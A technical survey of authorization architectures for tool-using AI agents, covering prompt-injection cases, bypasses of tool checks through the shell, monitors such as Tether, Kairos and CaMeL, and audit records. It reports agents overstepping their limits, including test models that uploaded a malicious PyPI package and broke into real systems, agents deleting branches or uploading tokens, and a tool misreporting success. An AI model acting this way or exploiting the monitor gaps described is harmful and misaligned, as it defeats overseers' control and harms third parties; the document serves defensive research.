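*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes what can happen otherwise. One of the messages contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the task was read-only. The second agent calls the payment service with a valid credential, and the service pays. This is an old problem called the confused deputy, in which someone tricks a program into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. The paper favors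 narrowing authority as it passes from the user to the agent, its sub-agents and finally the tools.

The objects include files, processes and network connections, as before. They also include the agent's own notes, settings and saved sessions, which influence what it does later, and remote objects such as a mailbox or a cloud database. A mailbox is awkward because it needs protection but may also contain hostile instructions.

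The model belongs outside the trusted computing base (TCB). *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares the model to an untrusted user, the harness to the kernel, and tools to system calls. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the model to a processor. Under either comparison, something other than the model has to check the model's requests.

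| Part | On a shared computer | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A process running for an analyst | An agent working for a particular user on a particular task |
| Object | A file, memory segment or device | The same, plus the agent's notes and settings, and remote accounts |
| Request | A system call | A tool call |
| Untrusted part | The report program | The model, and everything it reads |
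| TCB | The kernel, the hardware and the login program | The software that checks and carries out tool calls, everything beneath it, and whatever stores the credentials |

Many designers haven't separated the last two rows. Pirch and colleagues tested four general-purpose assistants, including OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that users extend with third-party add-ons. All four ran their file access checks at the same privilege level as their input processing, so an attacker who takes over the code that handles a hostile email can also change the file check.

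### Why a rule in the prompt is not a monitor

The easiest way to restrict an agent is to write a rule such as "stay in this directory" into its prompt. Li and colleagues find that such a rule fails all three of Anderson's requirements. The model may not follow the rule, so nothing guarantees that every access is checked. The rule reaches the model in the same input as web pages and tool results, so injected text can override it. Nobody can verify that the rule works, because its effect depends on a neural network that nobody can fully inspect.

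Developers can train models to give the operator's instructions priority over text in a document. Surapani and colleagues value this training as a first filter because it reduces the number of bad requests that reach the real check. But it makes obedience more likely without guaranteeing it, and it produces no record of a decision.

The title *Ring-0 by Default* refers to the most privileged ring in systems like Multics. Li and colleagues argue that in about three years agents acquired the functions of an operating system but few of its protections, so any output from the model runs with the user's full authority. To test this, they searched agents' documentation, source code and the research literature for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks.

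| Verdict | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | Works essentially as it does in an operating system | 11 |
| Degraded | Exists, but its protection depends on the model's cooperation or on a check that another path avoids | 26 |
| Missing | They found no counterpart | 65 |
| Mutated | Works so differently that the usual reasoning about it fails | 14 |

They consider the degraded mechanisms the most dangerous, because the system appears protected. Four of the 11 isomorphic mechanisms are protections, and all four act at the boundary between the agent and its host.

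For 84 of the 116 mechanisms, the verdict rests on the researchers' analysis of documentation and design. They tested another 25 experimentally. The results matched the analysis for 16, made it more precise for seven, and changed two verdicts from missing to degraded. This is reassuring, but they chose those 25 because they were practical to test and because the documentation often wasn't enough to reach a verdict, so the error rate among the rest could be higher or lower.

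### Thirteen experiments on three coding agents

The experiments used three command-line agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Li and colleagues connected all three to the same model and ran each test in a fresh container, an isolated environment with no internet access. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued the tool calls, to test whether the harness would block a given action if a model attempted it. In others, the model issued its own tool calls, usually in five runs per setting. The researchers judged the results from the files and processes in the container, since a tool's own report might be wrong.

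In the clearest result, Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write a file outside the project directory, even in bypass mode, which turns off requests for the user's approval. But a shell command could write the same file. In all five runs with a real model, the model eventually used the shell, four times after the file tool had refused. A user who saw the refusal might reasonably have thought the agent could not write outside the directory.

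The other two agents' file tools had no such check in bypass mode. In its ordinary modes, Codex CLI uses a sandbox enforced by the operating system's kernel, while Claude Code asks for approval.

Network access followed the same pattern. Claude Code's and Gemini CLI's web-fetching tools check the destination, but a shell command could reach an internal machine under all three agents. With a real model, Codex CLI's agent reached the machine in five of five runs, Gemini CLI's in one and Claude Code's in none. Claude Code's harness would have allowed the connection, so that result depended on the model's behavior.

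Two of the products can use a second model to review proposed actions. When the researchers made this reviewer fail, for instance by making it return an empty reply, both products blocked the action in all ten tests. The weakness is that the reviewer's input includes text written by the agent it is reviewing. Li and colleagues didn't try to exploit this.

Some of the other results were:

| Test | Result |
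|---|---|
| Editing the agent's own settings file | All three agents could do it in bypass mode |
| Saving a note for later | All three loaded it into the model's input in the next session |
| Giving the agent a false time | The agent believed a tool in 15 of 15 runs, but ignored a false date in a file in all 30 |
| Stopping a background task | Codex CLI stopped it. Claude Code reported success while the process kept running. Gemini CLI had no tool for this |
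| Starting a sub-agent | It could write outside the project exactly when its parent could, in 45 of 45 runs |
| Asking for a secret in another process's environment | Codex CLI's agent printed it in five of five runs and Claude Code's in four. Gemini CLI's always masked it |

The study covers one model and particular product versions with no person watching, and anyone who uses bypass mode has chosen to have fewer checks. But the shell result follows from the design, not the model, because a check inside one tool can't control what another tool does.

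### A boundary that was missing

Seven test runs of Claude models lacked the network isolation that Li and colleagues used. In each run, a model had to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models had internet access, although their prompts stated that they did not. In its first report, in July 2026, Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with the partner that ran the evaluations.

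Anthropic's fuller assessment, in September, groups the runs into four incidents. In each, a model gained unauthorized access to real systems. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise.

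Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the exercise with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model behaved much the same until the evidence was unambiguous. A monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed this incident because the reasoning would have misled it too. A network boundary wouldn't have had this weakness, since it blocks connections regardless of the model's reasoning.

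Anthropic thinks proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, though it also wants its models to behave well when isolation fails. Trying to reach an outside address from inside each environment before the run would have exposed the mistake.

Isolation isn't always an option. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. A monitor there would have had to tell permitted destinations from forbidden ones.

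OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company contains models in layers during research, with no live internet access in frontier training and with restricted sandboxes, virtual machines and network boundaries around the models.

### One command at four positions

A designer can put the check in the agent harness, in a separate proxy that receives tool calls, at the operating system or sandbox boundary, or in the service that holds the credentials.

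| Position | What it sees | What can go around it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent harness | The user's request, earlier steps and the proposed call | Programs started by the shell, and tools without the check | Little delay, but each harness needs its own version |
| Proxy for tool calls | The tool's name and arguments, and sometimes whom the agent is working for | Any tool the agent can reach directly | Some delay, and rules for every tool |
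| Operating system or sandbox | Files, processes and connections, whichever program uses them | Flaws in the kernel, gaps in the configuration, and misuse of permitted connections | Some delay, and broken tasks if the rules are too strict |
| Service that holds the credentials | The account, the operation and the data sent | Another valid credential, and anything that needs no credential | Delay on each request, and setup at every service |

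Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, use an example that shows how much these views differ. In a slightly altered version, an agent may read a confidential inventory called servers.csv and may post routine reports to the company's status page. It proposes this command:

`curl --json @report.txt "$STATUS_PAGE"`

The program curl sends the contents of report.txt to the address stored in the variable STATUS_PAGE. Whether that is safe depends on what the file and the variable contain, and an earlier command may have changed either.

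A check in the harness receives this text before the command runs. It also has the user's request for a status report, which makes the command look reasonable. But it can't determine where the variable points unless it expands the variable exactly as the shell will. To detect whether an earlier command copied the inventory into report.txt, it must also have interpreted every earlier command correctly.

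The proxy receives a call to a tool named "shell" with one long string as its argument. It has the same difficulty with the string and may have less information about the task. Its advantage is that it can run under another account or on another machine, where the agent can't edit its settings. But if the shell runs on the agent's own machine, curl's connection to the outside doesn't pass through the proxy.

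By the time the operating system acts, the shell has replaced the variable with a real address. The operating system can detect that a process opens report.txt and connects to that address, just as it could if a Python script did the work. It can block the connection, but it has no information about the agent's purpose, and encryption usually hides what the process sends. The boundary also has to cover every route out. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a model in training at OpenAI gained limited internet access in September 2026 through a misconfiguration of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses.

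The status page has access to the account and the text of the report. It can refuse an account that lacks permission to post, but it can't determine which file the text came from. If the variable points to an attacker's server, the request never reaches the status page, and the attacker's server won't require a credential. Controlling credentials therefore protects the company's services but doesn't by itself keep the inventory secret.

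A structured tool call would be easier to judge than a command line. A command line is a small program, so the monitor has to predict what it will do, and `python3 send.py` could post a report or delete every file. Suppose instead that the agent has no shell, only a tool called post_status with one field for the file and another for the page. The monitor can compare the page with an approved list before anything runs, and a properly written tool can only post. But the call doesn't show whether report.txt now contains the inventory, so the monitor also has to track where data has been.

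According to Surapani and colleagues, a check near the model generally has more information about the task, while one near the resource is harder to bypass. They recommend using checks at several positions together. For example, a sandbox can block a command that would delete the whole disk, but it can't determine whether the user's task includes sending a particular email.

### Tether runs the command before judging it

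Tether, developed largely at Google and Google DeepMind, avoids predicting what a command will do. It runs the command in a temporary environment and observes the effects:

1. The command works on a temporary layer over the real files, so its changes don't yet affect them.
2. A tracer records the command's system calls, and a local proxy holds each outgoing network request.
3. Tether translates what it has observed into simpler actions, such as copying a file or uploading one.
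4. It checks these actions against a policy. If the policy allows them, it forwards the request and, once the command has finished, makes the file changes permanent. Otherwise it discards them.

Tether also attaches a label to each file and updates it as data moves. Suppose that servers.csv is labeled Sensitive and report.txt is labeled Public. Tether allows the agent to post report.txt. If the agent then copies servers.csv over report.txt, the label on report.txt changes to Sensitive, and Tether refuses the same post command. Copying servers.csv through several temporary files first makes no difference, because each copy gets the same label.

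System calls show which files a program has read and written, but not how it used the data. Tether therefore treats any file a script writes as containing data from every file the script has already read. This catches disguised copies, but it also produces false alarms, for example when a search through the whole disk opens secret files whose contents the agent never uses.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs, some harmless and some containing attacks, from two benchmarks. They compared Tether with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a model reviews the agent's actions. They also tried giving that model Tether's policy to follow.

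| Benchmark | Monitor | Attack runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3 percent) |
| | Auto Mode | 173 of 199 | 77 of 218 (35.3 percent) |
| | Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 164 of 199 | 32 of 218 (14.7 percent) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0 percent) |
| | Auto Mode | 142 of 145 | 78 of 1,372 (5.7 percent) |
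| | Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 143 of 145 | 23 of 1,372 (1.7 percent) |

The perfect score covers only runs whose actions Tether could trace and model. Sistla and colleagues excluded runs with background processes and database queries, though Tether can block both outright. They estimate that 28.2 percent of runs in the first benchmark and 22.1 percent in the second need a judgment about content that no formal monitor can make. For example, an agent might add malicious code to a file it is allowed to edit.

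Tether's policy was also refined using benchmark runs, so it may do less well on unfamiliar tasks. This tuning also gives Tether an advantage in the comparison with Auto Mode, although giving Auto Mode the same policy removes part of it.

In a separate test, an agent tried to defeat Tether and adapted to its refusals. The agent's success rate fell from 40 percent to zero over three versions of Tether as the researchers fixed gaps, such as a failure to track hard links (second names for the same file). Anderson distrusted this find-and-fix method, and the final result does not rule out gaps that this agent missed.

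Tether also can't take back a request once it has forwarded it. If a command makes a permitted upload and then tries a forbidden file change, Tether can undo the change but not the upload. Ligatti and colleagues noted this limit for monitors that hold back a program's actions.

### A broker that keeps the credentials

An agent that manages cloud servers can do most of its damage through the cloud provider, outside any local sandbox. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) starts from the rule that no agent holds credentials for changing production systems. Only a separate program, the broker, can obtain them.

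For example, an agent may want to open a port in a firewall:

1. The agent proposes the exact change, including the port and the range of addresses.
2. A separate approval service examines the proposal and signs a certificate for it.
3. The agent sends the certificate and its request to the broker. The broker checks the signature, compares the request with the certificate, and makes sure that the certificate is current and unused.
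4. The broker looks at the firewall's present state. If someone has removed that part of the network since the approval, it refuses.
5. If everything matches, the broker obtains a temporary credential limited to this task, makes the change and signs a record of the result.

Step 4 reduces the gap between check and use, the weakness Watson exploited in system-call wrappers. It can't close the gap completely, because a cloud provider's report of its own state may be slightly out of date.

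The rule works only if the cloud provider refuses changes from everyone except the broker and the sessions it starts. One forgotten key in a developer's settings file would let an agent bypass the certificates, checks and records. He and Yu state this assumption explicitly, and their security proof depends on it. The agent must also have no access to emergency accounts for human operators.

The broker added 28.2 milliseconds to a typical change in Kubernetes, a system for managing groups of servers. It added 136.9 milliseconds to a firewall change on Amazon's cloud, which took about 222 milliseconds instead of 85. Most of that delay came from checking the firewall's state and obtaining the credential. The delay hardly matters for a firewall change, but it would be too long for a system that makes thousands of adjustments a second. The agents also can't make any changes while the broker is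 down.

He and Yu tested the broker against nine kinds of fault and attack, such as reused certificates and altered requests, and it refused all 1,000 cases of each. These tests show that the checks work as written, but they don't cover whether an organization has removed every other credential, which is probably the harder task.

Revoking a certificate took up to 5.2 seconds to take full effect, because the broker polls for updates every five seconds. A temporary credential on Amazon's cloud lasts at least 15 minutes, so anyone who steals one can keep using it within its limits. The broker also doesn't check whether a change is wise, so it will carry out a harmful proposal if the approval service signs it.

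### Which of Anderson's requirements each design meets

| Design | Always invoked? | Tamper-proof? | Small enough to verify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt | No | No | No |
| Check in the harness | Only for the tools it covers | Only if the agent can't change the harness or its settings | Perhaps, if designers separate the check from the rest |
| Proxy for tool calls | Only if the agent has no other route to the tools | Yes, if it runs where the agent can't reach it | Perhaps, for structured calls |
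| Sandbox | Yes for local files and connections, if the configuration leaves no gaps | Yes, unless the kernel has an exploitable flaw | Not with an ordinary kernel |
| Tether | Yes for the commands it can trace, if it blocks everything else | Yes, on the same condition as a sandbox | The policy is, but the tracer and kernel aren't |
| Credential broker | Yes for changes to a service, if no agent has another credential | Yes, if the broker and the provider's access controls are secure | Perhaps the broker, at 4,200 lines, but not the cloud provider |

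Li and colleagues judge that the sandbox fully meets the third requirement, but their test is easier to pass than Anderson's. They ask whether someone can check the *policy* in advance, and a short list of permitted directories passes. Anderson asked whether someone could analyze the *mechanism* completely. A container depends on the Linux kernel, which is far too large to analyze that way. A sandbox built on a verified kernel such as seL4 could come much closer to meeting Anderson's requirement.

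The designs are stronger in combination because each can meet a condition that another depends on. If a sandbox blocks every outside connection except one to a broker or proxy, the agent can't use its shell to bypass it. The designer can then concentrate on verifying the sandbox and that broker or proxy. Rushby and Randell's network of untrusted UNIX machines had the same structure.

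## Writing rules for an AI agent's actions

A monitor around an AI agent still needs rules to enforce. Before a payroll clerk starts work, an employer can list what the clerk may do, because the job stays much the same from day to day. An agent's job changes with each request, and the user states it in ordinary language. Sending a file to a stranger may be necessary for one request and a serious leak during the next. The source of the instruction matters too. The agent should probably use a stranger's address if the user typed it, but not if it came from a web page.

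Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the unread messages in an inbox. One message, from an outsider, contains an instruction to forward the file salaries.xlsx to an outside address. The agent has tools for reading email, reading files and sending email, and the user has the right to use them all. The monitor has to block the forwarding while still allowing the summary.

### Fixed permissions

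The simplest rules list the tools an agent may call and the arguments it may pass. For this task, the list could allow the agent only to read messages. The agent then can't forward the file, however persuasive the outsider's message is.

Each task needs a suitable list. Progent, a system by Tianneng Shi and colleagues, uses a language model to derive the list from the user's request. The model can refine the list as the agent works, but the user has to approve any expansion.

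Fixed lists work less well when the task needs a dangerous tool. If the user wants the summary sent to a colleague, the list can allow messages only to that colleague's address, which still blocks the outsider. But it can't include an address the agent hasn't looked up yet. It also can't distinguish the summary from the text of the salary file when the agent messages the colleague.

### Rules that remember earlier actions

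Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, describe a rule language whose monitor remembers an agent's earlier calls. Suppose the user also wants the agent to send the public part of a private report to Alice, whose address is in the company directory. The application's developer can set these rules before the agent starts:

- The recipient must be the address that the directory returned for Alice.
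- The body must come from a particular tool that removes the report's private fields.
- The agent may try to send one message, and a failed attempt counts.

The agent refers to stored results by name instead of passing their text, so the monitor can look up which call produced each one.

| Proposed message | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public part of the report, to Alice | Allowed | It meets all the rules |
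| Whole report, to Alice | Refused | The text is still confidential |
| Public part, to the outsider's address | Refused | The directory gave a different address |
| Public part, to Alice again after a failure | Refused | The first attempt used up the permission |
| Harmless text from another tool, to Alice | Refused | The wrong tool produced it |

These rules have a gap. The agent could run the outsider's text through the tool that removes private fields and send Alice the result. Shivakumar and colleagues closed the gap by adding a rule requiring the tool's input to be the report itself. The monitor enforces only the rules that someone has written, so it couldn't have derived this one from the user's intentions.

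Limits on how many times a permission can be used also make rules harder to change safely. Suppose one permission allows a single deletion of file B, and a second allows a single deletion of file A. The agent can delete A and then B, which is a legitimate task. A developer then widens the first permission to cover either file. The monitor uses the first permission that fits, so deleting A uses up the widened one, and the agent can no longer delete B. It can now delete A twice, which the original rules forbade. Agenra includes a checker for such changes. Of 51 test revisions, it approved all 21 that kept every legitimate sequence of calls working and none of the other 30.

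In trials with two language models, injected text made an unguarded agent send the raw report in 15 of 20 runs with Qwen and 1 of 20 with Hermes. Agenra reduced both counts to zero, but so did a simpler, hand-written guard. The attacks still disrupted the work. Qwen completed the task in only 5 of the 20 runs and Hermes in 10, with or without a guard.

### Rules that follow the data

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, describes how it works:

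1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a second, quarantined model, which can only return a value.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. It checks these tags against a policy before each tool call.

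A simplified program for the email task might be:

```
messages = read_unread()
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarize these", messages)
show_user(summary)
```

The outsider's message reaches only the quarantined model. It can change the summary, but it can't add a line that sends a file.

This separation doesn't protect a task whose details come from an email. Suppose the user asks the agent to send salaries.xlsx to the address in the finance director's latest message. The program has to get the address from the quarantined model, and hidden text in the message could make that model return the attacker's address instead. But the file's tag lists who may read it, so the policy can block sending it to anyone else.

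### Holding an action until more is known

The monitors described so far decide on each call when the agent makes it. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that can leave a decision open while the agent carries on with later steps. Kairos runs the agent in a small virtual machine and checks the file changes and network requests that leave it. Like Tether, it can keep file changes in a temporary layer.

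Its policy gives one of three answers:

- **Refuse** an action that an explicit rule forbids.
- **Release** an action if the values that steer it, such as the recipient, come from a trusted source, and its data may go to that destination.
- **Defer** anything else.

The agent keeps working on a copy of the files and receives a stand-in reply to any request that Kairos is holding. A person or a language model reviews each deferred action and decides whether to release it. The reviewer receives the user's request, the origin of each value and a record of what the agent did.

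In the email example, the outside address appears only in the outsider's message, so Kairos defers the forwarding while the agent continues with the summary. The reviewer checks the held message against the user's request and rejects it, and Kairos notifies the agent that the file was not sent.

Refusing immediately would have worked just as well there. Holding an action helps when the first step of an attack looks like ordinary work. Suppose an agent is setting up a software project from a stranger's guide, and one step is to install a hook. A hook is a script that runs automatically whenever someone saves a set of changes. Many projects use hooks, so refusing them all would block legitimate work, but releasing this one could leave an attacker's script in the project.

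Kairos holds the hook and lets the agent continue. When the agent saves its changes, the hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to an outside server. The policy blocks this request, and the reviewer now has evidence for discarding the hook as well.

Kairos can, in effect, enforce the rule "keep this script only if it does nothing forbidden when it runs". A monitor that has to decide immediately can't enforce this rule, because the script hasn't run yet. Ligatti and colleagues had proved that a monitor can enforce more kinds of rule if it can hold actions back.

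Some requests can't wait. If the agent needs the text of a web page to continue, the reviewer must decide on the request before it goes out.

### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

Hempel and colleagues compared several defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 prompt injection cases across four simulated applications. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, and nobody was available to approve blocked actions.

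| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Progent's permissions | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos, refusing everything it would defer | About the same as Kairos | 42.7% | 34.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

CaMeL stopped almost every attack but completed fewer than half the tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the drop in completed tasks on AgentDojo comparatively modest and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning. But in Hempel and colleagues' tests with another model, Qwen3.6-35B, CaMeL completed 40.4 percent of tasks, compared with 87.0 percent for the unprotected agent. This is a large drop, though it would probably be smaller if a person could approve some of the blocked actions.

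Kairos had the best balance. Its small lead over the unprotected agent without an attack is probably noise, since the researchers ran each configuration only once. In the fourth row, refusing every doubtful action halves the number of tasks completed, but that test removed both the holding and the reviewer, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. None of the benchmarks includes an attack whose steps each look legitimate, like the one with the hook, so the case for holding rests more on the argument than on these results. The tests also used simulated tools, so Kairos received named tool calls rather than the raw file and network operations it would handle in practice.

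Fixed permissions did much worse on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks in which the agent discovers what to do along the way. Without an attack, Progent completed 6.7 percent of these tasks, compared with 51.7 percent for Kairos and 53.3 percent for an unprotected agent. Both defenses let only 1.7 percent of attacks succeed. Under attack, Kairos completed 37.1 percent of tasks, compared with 55.5 percent for an agent with no defense, partly because later steps depended on actions Kairos was holding.

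On AutoDojo, where an attacker rewrites each injection over six rounds, 52.4 percent of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent, 8.8 percent against Kairos and 7.7 percent against Progent. The attacks that succeeded against Kairos targeted tasks in which the user told the agent to follow a document, and the reviewer treated the document's instructions as the user's own.

### A proof about the monitor

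Benchmarks can't show that no attack will work. Two papers from 2026 prove guarantees, using proof checkers.

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) describes contracts for agents that test websites for security flaws. Each contract states which targets and actions are permitted, how much the agent may do, and where it may send its findings. One example allows only two kinds of web request, GET and HEAD, to subdomains of example.com, with a limit of 10,000 requests. If a permitted page redirects the agent to another company's domain, the monitor blocks the next request.

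Let P be any finite sequence of actions the agent proposes, and let Run_C(P) be the actions that the monitor allows under contract C. The main theorem is that

Run_C(P) satisfies C, for every P.

The proof adds one action at a time. If the monitor blocks an action, the sequence of allowed actions doesn't change. If it allows one, that action has already passed the contract's checks. The proof doesn't depend on any assumption about the model, so it applies even if an attacker controls the model completely.

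The theorem assumes that every action covered by the contract reaches the monitor, correctly described, before it takes effect. David and colleagues call this the Effect Observability Assumption. It includes Anderson's requirement that the mechanism always be invoked. Satisfying the assumption is much harder than proving the theorem.

A contract that allows email only to company addresses would stop the agent from forwarding the salary file to the outsider. But the theorem doesn't cover information hidden inside a permitted message or in the timing of messages. The monitor checks the data type declared for a message, so the tool that declares it has to be right.

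### Comparison with an agent that ignores injections

In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) asks what an injection lets an attacker learn. Under a strict definition of security, nothing the attacker receives could depend on the user's private data. That would rule out an assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's free times, since an attacker can send a meeting request too.

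Dongol instead compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both follow the same plan under the same monitor, but the reference agent never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if, for any two possible values of the private data,

an attacker can distinguish them using the real agent ⇒ an attacker can distinguish them using the reference agent.

In the email example, the reference agent only shows the user a summary, so the outsider learns nothing. If the real agent forwards the salary file, it fails the test.

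The monitor can prevent this with a fence, which withdraws tools when the agent first reads untrusted content. Dongol proves that if the fence withdraws every tool an injection could call and never restores them, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan. If the monitor waits until after the agent has read the outsider's message to withdraw the email tool, the agent may already have sent an email.

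The theorem covers agents that fix their plan before reading untrusted content. It also assumes that each injection causes a single tool call, and that the model doesn't use private data to decide when to obey. The deployment must meet seven further conditions:

- Trusted software runs the plan.
- The model can reach tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor.
- Untrusted content reaches the model only after the monitor has allowed the read.
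- The attacker can't detect refusals.
- The attacker can't observe the monitor's state, or the agent's internal steps and their timing.
- A new session clears everything the model has kept from untrusted content.
- The attacker can't write to the sources that the plan trusts.

Agents that choose each call as they go, as coding agents usually do, have no fixed plan, so there is no reference agent to compare them with.

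Relative security doesn't measure usefulness, so a monitor that refuses everything passes the test. A fence stops the agent from sending even a legitimate reply after it has read its email, but the comparison doesn't count this as a loss because the reference agent has the same fence.

The definition can also be too lenient. Suppose the reference agent tells anyone whether their guess at a PIN is correct. An attacker could then distinguish any two PINs by guessing one of them. The definition therefore accepts an injection that reveals the whole PIN at once, even though a single guess reveals much less. Dongol gives a stricter version that rules this out.

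Dongol also examines user approval and CaMeL-style tags. If a user approves the agent's next email without approving its text, an injection can use that approval to send private data first. Approving the exact text prevents this. In one example, an agent with CaMeL-style tags was secure only because the monitor refused every reply, including the honest one. In another, the plan sent either a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers were public, so the tags allowed them, but the choice between them revealed private information. Dongol didn't model CaMeL's stricter mode, which is designed to prevent this.

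### What a refusal reveals

A refusal can also give away information. Suppose the outsider's message tells the agent to open layoffs.xlsx and report what happens. The monitor returns "permission denied", but would have returned "file not found" if the file didn't exist. The agent now knows the file exists and could tell the outsider in a short, harmless-looking email. Rules that track data don't catch this leak, because the agent never received any of the file's contents. An attacker could try many file names to find out which protected files exist.

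This attack gives *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) its title, and the paper compares it to Lampson's covert channels. Chinaei's monitor, ARM, records tool calls, refusals and the data that passes between calls in a graph. It links each refusal to the agent's next call, which may depend on what the agent learned from the refusal, and blocks that call. ARM blocked all three scripted attacks in a test, though only one of them used a refusal in this way. A simpler monitor that checked only whether data had appeared in an earlier call missed all three.

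ARM has no access to the model's reasons, so it also blocks a harmless call that happens to follow a refusal. If the published algorithm is taken literally, one refusal could block the rest of the session, because each blocked call is itself a refusal that links to the next call. Chinaei acknowledges the false alarms and suggests refinements such as an adjustable time window.

Giving the same answer for a missing file and a forbidden one would withhold much of the information with smaller drawbacks, but an honest agent would have more trouble explaining to the user why it couldn't finish. The monitor should still report that the action failed, or the agent may assume that it worked.

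### A second model as reviewer

Auto Mode, the model reviewer that Sistla and colleagues compared with Tether, now checks each tool call by default on several subscription plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

A reviewer's main advantage over fixed rules is that it can apply the user's request to situations the rule writers didn't foresee. Anthropic describes incidents in which overeager agents deleted remote branches from a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a live database. A rule could forbid any of these actions, but each might be appropriate in another task.

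The usual alternative, asking the user to approve each action, works badly in practice. Hightower (2026), citing Anthropic's figures, reports that people approved 97 percent of requests. In Anthropic's study, people caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, while the reviewing model caught 89 percent.

Fixed rules are more predictable. Someone can inspect them in advance, and injected text can't talk them into an exception. A reviewer that misses even a small share of attacks may eventually let a persistent attacker through. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* gives earlier figures for Anthropic's reviewer, which blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions and missed 17 percent of overeager ones. If an attacker faced the same miss rate and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be

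1 − 0.83⁵ ≈ 61 percent.

Designers also have to decide what the reviewer may read. *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code* explains that Anthropic's reviewer doesn't receive the results of tool calls, so that text in a file or web page can't influence it. This reviewer could still block the agent from forwarding the salary file, which has nothing to do with a summary. But if the user had written "do what Bob's email asks", it couldn't compare the agent's actions with Bob's email. The reviewer in Kairos can make that comparison because it receives the untrusted text, but the text may also influence its decision.

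Written rules can make a reviewer more accurate. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested 23 models on made-up tool calls, with and without examples of what each rule does and doesn't cover. The examples helped every model catch more violations. With them, Jev 1.14 caught 98.2 percent of violations, up from 89.3 percent, and interrupted 4.8 percent of harmless actions, down from 30.6 percent.

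Kairos uses both approaches. In AgentDojo runs without an attack, its policy released 83 percent of actions without consulting the reviewer. The reviewer can release an action that the policy has deferred, but it can't overturn a refusal. This seems the best division of work, since fixed rules can forbid the worst actions outright and leave the unclear cases to the reviewer. The benchmark didn't test that protection, however, because the policy was deliberately written without any rules that refuse actions.

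### Harm through permitted actions

An agent can also do harm without taking any action the rules forbid. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) extends the comparison with a reference agent from what an attacker learns to what an attacker can make the agent do. For example, a user might ask the agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the agent obeys hidden text telling it to make a second payment or delete the email, it fails the test, because no invoice could make the reference agent do either.

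If the injected text is "change the payee to Mallory", the agent passes, because the reference agent would also pay Mallory if the invoice named Mallory as the payee. The attacker gains no more from the injection than from a false invoice, but the money still goes to the wrong person. To prevent this, the user or the developer has to change the task, for instance by requiring the payee to match a list of known suppliers.

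Even the email summary can do harm. The outsider's message might falsely say that tomorrow's board meeting has moved to Friday, and the agent might repeat this as fact. The user would then miss the meeting, even though the agent broke no access rule. It read only the inbox and showed its answer only to the user, as the task requires.

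## Recording what an AI agent did

If an agent's summary gives the wrong date for a board meeting and the user misses it, the user will want to know which message the date came from. A log entry showing that the agent successfully read the inbox at 9:14 doesn't identify the message. An agent's record therefore needs more detail than the Orange Book required in 1985.

### A record for one tool call

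*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented firm whose agent summarizes case files and emails documents. The table adds some made-up details to the record of one such email, and starts with the fields the Orange Book already required.

| Field | Origin | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1985 | 4 March 2026, 10:02:14 |
| Identity | 1985 | Document agent 2.4.1, using its own mail account |
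| Event | 1985 | Send email |
| Object | 1985 | Outside lawyer's mailbox |
| Outcome | 1985 | Mail gateway delivered it at 10:02:15 |
| Person it acts for | Added | Alvarez, who asked it to send the lawyer a case summary |
| Model version | Added | Model release of 12 February, with tool definitions version 9 |
| Arguments | Added | Lawyer's full address, subject line, hash of the attachment |
| Source of inputs | Added | Address from Alvarez's request, attachment from the case folder |
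| Approval | Added | Grant g-5531, which Alvarez approved at 10:02:11 for this recipient and attachment |
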